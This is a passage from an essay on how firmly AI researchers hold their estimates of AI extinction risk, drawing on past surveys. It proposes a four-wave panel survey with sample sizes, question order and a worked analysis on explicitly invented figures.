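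In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed a more typical group of 97 researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who gave any answer, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both.

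Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this change in people with thoughts on both sides, and it took only minutes. The count is rough because one person sorted most of the answers into categories and Gates didn't check all of them. Some of the 18 may also have accepted one version of the argument and rejected another.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed the researchers a yes-or-no question, quoted in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* as "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" Of the 86 people contacted, 82 replied, an unusually high rate for a survey of this field. Of those who replied, 51% said yes, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new in their work.

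If a single conversation can affect half of these researchers for months, many of them probably didn't have firm views beforehand. Gates also saw tentative signs that the effect was more common among people new to AI safety. But the question didn't cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction, and some people may have said yes to be kind to an interviewer they had liked. A researcher with a well-developed view can also learn something from a good conversation. Asking for a probability before the interview and again months afterwards would have shown how much the answers had moved.

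### What happened at the Harvard event

Two of the people behind the March 2026 event at Harvard asked attendees for a probability twice, but only about an hour apart. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

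*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from a self-selected group that included only eight faculty members or academic researchers of any kind, so its results don't show how worried AI researchers are. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The important question here is whose answers changed, and the paper breaks this down by how much people had already heard or read about the subject.

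| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Kept the same band | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

At the Harvard event, people who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less after hearing the arguments, although familiarity had made no significant difference to the estimates beforehand. ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave the same median as everyone else. Given the Harvard result, this agreement is poor evidence that the two groups hold their views equally firmly.

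There are other explanations for the gradient. Soares presumably repeated arguments that experienced audience members already knew, so they had less reason to move even if their opinions were weak. People rated their own familiarity only after the event. The bands were up to 20 percentage points wide, so somebody who went from 42% to 58% counted as unchanged. The first median fell in the band labelled "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for a person with no idea.

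The newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. They may have left with opinions they didn't have an hour earlier, but nobody asked them again the following month, so we don't know whether those opinions lasted.

### How consistent other experts are

To judge whether AI researchers are unusually inconsistent, we need to know how often other professionals repeat their own judgements. Robert Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals in medicine, psychology, meteorology, personnel management and business judged the same cases twice, either within one session or from a few days to several months apart. Average consistency differed between fields, and between repeats within a session and repeats after a delay. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager", so there is no general figure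 to compare AI researchers with.

Such a figure would be of limited use anyway. A doctor who reads the same scan twice is doing a familiar task and often finds out later whether the diagnosis was right, but people who estimate the probability of extinction have neither advantage.

Climate science is a closer comparison. In 2010, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading experts to estimate how the ice sheets will behave and how much they will add to sea levels this century. In 2012 they asked experts the same eleven main questions again. Like AI researchers, these experts had to estimate something uncertain, very important and decades away, but they had measurements of real ice sheets to go on, so they should have found it easier to be consistent.

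The study's design would suit AI researchers well. *Quantifying Uncertainty on Thin Ice*, an article about the study in *Resources*, reproduces charts of each expert's range for 2010 beside their range for 2012. Readers can see whether a particular expert's two ranges overlap. No published chart from an AI survey lets readers make that comparison for existential risk.

In 2012, Bamber and Aspinall also asked the experts whether they felt their judgements had changed significantly. This question separates people who have knowingly revised their views from people who believe they are repeating themselves, a difference that turnover figures don't show.

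### The missing figure for existential risk

No published study reports how consistently individual AI researchers estimate existential risk when asked twice. The closest available data are the paired answers of 68 people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues would only have to correlate the two percentages each person gave for "extremely bad" outcomes and count how many people's estimates crossed 10%.

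A correlation near zero between the two waves would mean that hardly any of the 2016 answers reflected a lasting view. A correlation of 0.8 would be hard to explain unless most of the panel had real opinions or gave the same number out of habit. A correlation around 0.4 would do little to settle the argument, because two waves can't show why people's answers changed. The result would also describe the field before ChatGPT and the 2023 public statement on extinction, and many researchers may have formed a view since then.

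AI Impacts may have more recent pairs of answers from the same people. It invited NeurIPS and ICML authors in both 2022 and 2023, and many people publish at those conferences year after year. If it reinvited half of the 738 respondents from 2022 and 15% of them replied, about 55 people answered both surveys. Nearly all of them should have answered the "extremely bad" question twice, since it was the only one that went to everyone in 2023. The published data are anonymous, so only AI Impacts could match the answers, and only if it recorded who gave them.

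The tournament's records could show how much estimates of extinction risk change over months of argument, which is a harder test than asking the same question again. LEAP could measure the stability of these estimates fastest, by asking about extinction in several of its monthly surveys. But its members have been forecasting AI for more than a year, so steady answers from them wouldn't show that a vision researcher who has never forecast anything also has an opinion.

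## A complete study, with sample sizes and a worked analysis

A survey team has to question someone like the vision researcher more than once to find out whether she has an opinion. ESPAI already reaches such people because AI Impacts invites authors at the leading AI venues whether or not they care about risk. A team could survey the same population and combine all the tests in one study, with a first questionnaire of about 15 minutes (ESPAI's median was 16) and three short repeats.

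### The first questionnaire

Each question tells respondents a little more about what the team wants to know, so the least revealing ones come first.

| Order | Question | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How preoccupied they were with other things just before starting | Later questions can't affect the answer |
| 2 | What, if anything, worries them about AI, with room for five answers | Nothing has mentioned extinction yet |
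| 3 | How much they have thought about AI as a threat to humanity, and whether they have argued, taught or reviewed papers about it in the past year | People may exaggerate their earlier thinking once they have given a number |
| 4 | ESPAI's general extinction question, as a percentage, with a no-opinion option for a random half | No other number is on their minds |
| 5 | The lowest and highest figures they would call reasonable | A range given first could shape the number |
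| 6 | Unrelated questions, including a percentage on a familiar subject, such as the chance that two sets of reviewers would agree about a paper | This separates the two extinction questions and measures ordinary inconsistency |
| 7 | The extinction question again, as "1 in X", without examples | The first answer is several pages back |
| 8 | Why their figure isn't much higher, and why it isn't much lower | Having to give reasons first could change the figure |
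| 9 | The best argument of people who disagree with them, and which of four descriptions fits instrumental convergence | This question teaches the arguments |

Question 4 uses ESPAI's wording. Half the respondents get it without a no-opinion option, so they answer the same question as ESPAI's respondents. The other half can also choose "I have no view on this" or "I don't think this has a meaningful probability", which separates people like the vision researcher, who has no view, from people like the statistician, who doesn't think the probability is meaningful. Each respondent gets the same version in every wave.

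Asking question 3 early is a compromise. Sturgis and Smith found more made-up opinions among people who had just said they were interested in the subject, so asking about prior thought first may lead some people to make up an opinion. To test this, a random quarter of the sample could answer question 3 after question 7 instead. If fewer people in the other three quarters tick "I have no view", the early position is probably leading people to make up opinions.

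Jenke and King designed the preoccupation question, which asks how much worries about things like money, health or family were on people's minds. Only 6.2% of respondents changed their answer by the end of the same survey. Jenke and King recommend using the question to exclude preoccupied people, but warn that the results then describe a different group. About a third of their respondents said they were very or fairly preoccupied, and excluding that many AI researchers would leave out much of the field. It is better to keep everyone and report the results with and without the preoccupied respondents.

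Jenke and King also suggest dropping people who answer too fast to have read the question, and timing them on earlier questions instead of the one being studied. Using earlier questions is especially important here because a researcher whose colleagues ask for her estimate every week can type it in three seconds. A minimum response time on the extinction question would therefore remove some of the people with the firmest opinions.

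LEAP asks its members to explain their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues report that experts wrote 92 words on average and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. People who answer an unexpected email won't put in that much effort, so questions 8 and 9 should ask for one sentence each.

### Keeping early questions from affecting later ones

Each question needs its own page, without a back button, so that nobody can revise the list of worries after reading about extinction. The invitation should describe the subject as vaguely as ESPAI's did, but leave out the links to earlier surveys that ESPAI's emails included. Grace and colleagues report that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. The team should record the page on which each person leaves, because a jump in departures at the first mention of extinction would suggest that the subject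 is driving people away.

The repeat waves can't be vague about their subject, because people already know it. They should contain only the familiar question, the extinction question with its range, and a question about whether anything has changed the person's mind. They shouldn't show people their earlier answers. The last wave also asks for reasons again.

The wording has to stay the same throughout, even if the team finds a flaw in it. ESPAI's HLMI question covers the next 40 years, while its other questions cover 50. Grace and her co-authors say the difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and they kept it so that results from different survey years would remain comparable.

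If the team includes a fictitious item, such as the Lindqvist protocol, it should go on the last page of the last wave, so that anyone it irritates has no questions left to skip. The consent form should say that one question may concern something that doesn't exist. The page after the item should tell respondents that the protocol is invented, explain that the team wanted to see how readily people rate unfamiliar proposals, and let them withdraw the answer. The team should disclose this immediately, even though early respondents may warn their colleagues, because otherwise somebody might cite the protocol in a paper.

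### How many people to invite

Suppose 15% of those invited answer, as in ESPAI, and 70% of the remaining panel return for each repeat.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invitations that arrive | 7,800 |
| First wave (15%) | 1,170 |
| Second wave (70% of those) | 819 |
| Third wave | 573 |
| All four waves | about 400 |

If 20% of those 400 people cross the 10% line between two waves, the standard error of that figure is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 400, or 2 percentage points. In Converse's model, the share of people who answer at random is twice the turnover, so the estimate would be 40%, with a standard error of 4 points. Testing the model requires all four waves.

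Comparisons within the panel are less precise. If 100 of the 400 people can state the arguments on both sides and 300 can't, the difference between the two groups' turnover has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The study would reliably detect a gap of 15 points but could easily miss one of 5.

ESPAI's mailing was more than twice as large. AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails, of which 18,459 arrived, and 2,778 people responded. If it had surveyed them three more times and kept 70% each time, it would have ended with about 950 people and a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 2. That is a small gain for so many extra invitations. The team would do better to use some of them to recruit a fresh sample of 400 people at the time of the second wave, to check whether the first questionnaire had changed the panel's views. This would take about 2,700 more invitations, for a total of 10,500. If 8%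 of the addresses were dead, as in ESPAI, the team would need to collect about 11,400.

The calculation is more sensitive to how many people return for each wave. If only half returned each time, 146 would complete all four waves, and the error would be 3.3 points. Without reminders, the sample would also be smaller. In 2022, AI Impacts had a response rate of 8% to 9% from its first emails and about 17% after several reminders. At 8.5%, with the original return rate, 7,800 invitations would leave about 230 people at the end.

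A retention rate of 70% is a guess, but a plausible one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters on LEAP answered both the first wave and the repeat nine months later, though they had signed up for monthly surveys. Less encouragingly, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 40 of the 129 people who answered before the Harvard event didn't answer again about an hour later.

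### Payment, dropout and linking the waves

AI Impacts tested payment before its main 2023 mailing by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone. In the study proposed here, paying $50 for the first wave and $20 for each repeat would cost about $94,000, and the fresh sample would add $20,000. The total is similar to the roughly $100,000 that Katja Grace gives for ESPAI. She also describes how miserable it was to send money to 2,000 people across many countries and banking systems. Some countries don't allow the payments, so respondents need the option of donating to charity instead.

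The page with the extinction question should say that the payment is the same for every answer, including "I have no view", so that nobody feels obliged to give a number.

NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from the University of Michigan, distinguishes people the team can't find from people it can find but who don't reply. AI researchers change jobs often, and the email address on a paper may stop working when a doctoral student graduates. Asking for a second address in the first wave would prevent some of these losses, and a short message between waves would reveal dead addresses while there is still time to find new ones.

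People who drop out of the study may differ from those who stay. Suppose 30% of first-wave respondents had barely thought about the subject, but only 20% of those who finished had. If 36% of the people who had barely thought about it change sides, compared with 16% of everybody else, turnover among the finishers is 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 16, or 20%. Weighting that group back to its original 30% raises the figure to 22%. This correction assumes that the people who left would have behaved like similar people who stayed, which nobody can check. Between the first two waves, 164 of the 819 who returned would have changed sides, and 351 people are missing. Without the assumption, true turnover could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the missing changed, to 44%, if all of them did.

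To connect people's answers across waves, the team can send each of them a private web link containing a random code. Someone outside the team keeps the list that matches codes to email addresses, handles the payments, and destroys the list after the last wave. The invitation should promise confidentiality rather than anonymity, because answers can be traced to people until the list is destroyed.

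Wrongly linking two people's answers raises turnover, just as a lack of real opinions does. Two strangers will fall on different sides of the 10% line about half the time, so if 5% of the pairs join two different people, a true turnover of 20% appears as 21.5%. Asking in every wave what year people started their PhD catches most of these mistakes.

### AI news between the waves

The team could run repeat waves one, three and six months after the first. The gaps between pairs of waves would then range from one to six months, so the team could check whether turnover grows with the gap.

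News can also arrive during a survey wave. LEAP's spring 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and on 8 May the result came out showing that Anthropic's model had doubled the length of software task AI could reliably complete. People who answered after that date had evidence that earlier respondents lacked.

The team can make use of this problem by inviting a random half of the panel a week after the rest in every wave. If something dramatic happens between the two invitations, the difference between the halves' answers measures its effect.

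### Sorting people into three groups

The team should publish its rules for classifying each person from their answers before it collects any data, as AI Impacts did with its analysis plan for 2023. Under these rules, an opinion is real if the person had thought about the question before and gives a similar answer on another day.

- **Settled opinion.** She reports some earlier engagement with the subject and gives a reason of her own. All her later answers fall inside the range she gave in the first wave. The range is narrow, with its ends no more than 20 percentage points apart and the upper end at most five times the lower (anything below 1% counts as 1%).
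- **Imprecise opinion.** She meets the same conditions, but her range is wider. If it is more than 50 points wide, she also has to explain why she can't narrow it. This group includes people like the statistician, who refuse to give a probability and can defend the refusal.
- **No opinion.** This covers everyone else, including people who tick "I have no view".

A researcher whose estimate moves outside her range keeps her classification if she says what changed her mind and her estimate doesn't drift back. Two people should judge the reasons independently, without seeing the percentages, so that they don't take a very high or very low figure as a sign of ignorance.

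Suppose 400 people have completed all four waves, with these invented results.

| What the person did (invented figures) | People |
|---|---|
| Gave a reason and had engaged with the subject; all later answers inside the first range | 200 |
| The same, but moved once and named the evidence | 20 |
| Gave a reason and had engaged with the subject; left the range once without explanation | 30 |
| The same, but left it more than once | 20 |
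| Had no reason or no earlier engagement; all later answers inside the first range | 60 |
| The same, but left the range once | 10 |
| The same, but left it more than once | 30 |
| Ticked "I have no view" | 30 |

The 220 people with opinions are in the first two rows. The 60 people in the fifth row are the vision researchers, and a study that only counted changed answers would have wrongly classified them as having opinions.

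The next table shows the results under looser and stricter rules. The loose version allows one unexplained stray answer and doesn't require reasons or earlier engagement. The strict version also requires people to give the same main reason in the first and last waves, give a "1 in X" answer that falls inside their range, and pass the knowledge check.

| Rules (invented figures) | Settled | Imprecise | No opinion | Share of those with an opinion who first answered at least 10% |
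|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 42% | 38% | 20% | 45% |
| Standard | 25% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Strict | 18% | 12% | 70% | 50% |

The share without an opinion ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the rules applied to the same answers. The choice of rules adds far more uncertainty than chance does, since the standard error of the 45% estimate is only 2.5 points. A team that chose its rules after seeing these results could support almost any conclusion.

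Stricter rules aren't always better. In these invented results, the share of people giving at least 10% rises to half under the strict rules, possibly because of the knowledge check. Worried researchers tend to know the safety literature better, so a test on it removes more of the people who have considered the danger and dismissed it. The team should therefore accept any sensible account of the opposing argument in question 9, with or without the technical terms.

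### What made-up answers do to a headline

A survey without repeat waves can't sort people this way, but it can ask how far nonattitudes might have distorted its percentages. Let R be the share of respondents without an opinion, and b the share of those people who give at least 10%. The observed percentage is then R × b + (1 − R) × the percentage among people with real opinions. Rearranging gives:

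**percentage among people with opinions = (observed − R × b) / (1 − R)**

Suppose 40% of respondents have no opinion and answer as if tossing a coin, so half of them give at least 10%. On ESPAI's question about the next 100 years, 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. The coin-tossers account for 20 of those 41 points. The other 21 come from the 60% of respondents with opinions, so 21/60, or 35%, of them gave at least 10%. For the question about losing control of AI, the same correction changes 51% to 31/60, or 52%. Coin-tossers pull every percentage towards 50%, so the correction lowers the first figure by six points and raises the second by about one.

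A coin toss is a crude model of answers on a 0 to 100 scale, because most people who improvise, like the vision researcher, probably give a low number. The table repeats the calculation assuming that improvisers answer 10% or higher only one time in five, and again assuming that they never do.

| ESPAI question | Observed share giving at least 10% | If half of the improvisers do | If a fifth do | If none do |
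|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 38% | 30% | 50% | 63% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 41% | 35% | 55% | 68% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general question | 47% | 45% | 65% | 78% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 51% | 52% | 72% | 85% |

Under the second assumption, the correction changes direction. If 40% of ESPAI's respondents made up a low number, the survey understates how worried the rest are. Real concern is lower than the headline figure only if people without opinions tend to make up high numbers, but critics who say that many respondents had no opinion often assume it must be lower.

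A panel can rule out some combinations of assumptions. Suppose 20% of respondents cross the 10% line between waves, improvisers answer 10% or higher one time in five, and nobody else ever crosses. Improvisers must then make up 0.20 / (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 62.5%, of the sample. If 51% of all respondents answer 10% or higher, then 103% of the people with opinions would have to do so, which is impossible. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

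The half-sample with the no-opinion option also lets us estimate b. Suppose 41% of the half without the option give at least 10%. In the other half, 15% decline to answer and 44% of the rest give at least 10%. The people who would have declined must then account for 0.41 − 0.85 × 0.44, or 3.6 points, of the first half's 41. That is 24% of them (3.6 / 15). With 585 people in each half, the standard error of this estimate is nearly 20 points, so it could rule out only extreme values.

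Classifying individuals avoids the assumption. In the invented panel, 370 people gave a number in the first wave, and 170 of them (46%) answered 10% or more. Among the 220 with an opinion, 88 did (40%). Among the 150 who gave a number without having an opinion, 82 did (55%), which is close to an even split. Real researchers may behave quite differently, and nobody can say which way the headline figure would move until someone runs the panel.

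### Mistakes that spoil the study

Most mistakes leave a trace, provided that the team has collected the data that would reveal it.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The invitation gives away the subject | Many more people than in O'Donovan's survey name extinction in the open question |
| Codes join the wrong people | The year of starting a PhD changes between waves, and turnover is high even on familiar questions |
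| The first repeat comes too soon | Many people give exactly the same number after one month, and far fewer do after three |
| People rush | Turnover is close to 50% among the fastest respondents, on familiar questions as well as on extinction |
| People without opinions drop out | Those who left had reported less earlier thought and ticked "I have no view" more often |
| AI news changes people's minds | Most changes go in the same direction, and the fresh sample moves too |
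| The questionnaire gives people opinions | The panel moves but the fresh sample doesn't, and ranges narrow from wave to wave |
| The team changes the wording | Answers to that question jump in one wave, while answers to the others don't |
| The team deletes inconsistent answers | The published sample is smaller than the raw one, and turnover is higher in the raw data |

The last mistake would be to discard contradictory answers, as Grace and her co-authors did with answers about timing. That makes sense for a forecast, but in a study of nonattitudes those answers are evidence, and deleting them would make researchers' opinions look more settled than they are. The team should correct only obvious typing errors, such as "2033" entered as a number of years, and should report the results before and after any other exclusion.

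If people with no view on AI risk decline the first invitation, none of these comparisons can detect this, because those people never enter the data. Grace and colleagues checked public information on samples of people who did and didn't answer in 2023, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. The same check would show whether the panel has too few of particular kinds of researcher, and weighting could partly correct for that, but the check couldn't show what the missing people think.

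### Reporting the result in three sentences

Journalists will shorten whatever the team publishes, so the team should shorten it first. With the invented figures, the report could read:

We invited 7,800 authors who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,170 answered. Of these, 400 told us four times in six months how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 400, 25% had a settled opinion, 30% had an imprecise one and 45% had none that we could detect. Under looser or stricter rules, the last figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Of those with an opinion, 25% gave a range for the risk that was entirely at or above 10%, 35% gave one entirely below 10%, and 40% gave one that crossed 10%.

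The first sentence shows how many people dropped out. The third uses ranges, so that picking a different number from the same range doesn't look like a change of mind. It gives no median because answers cluster at round numbers, which would probably put the median at 5% or 10% whatever people believed. If an editor has room for only one sentence, it should be the second, because ESPAI has never been able to provide that figure.
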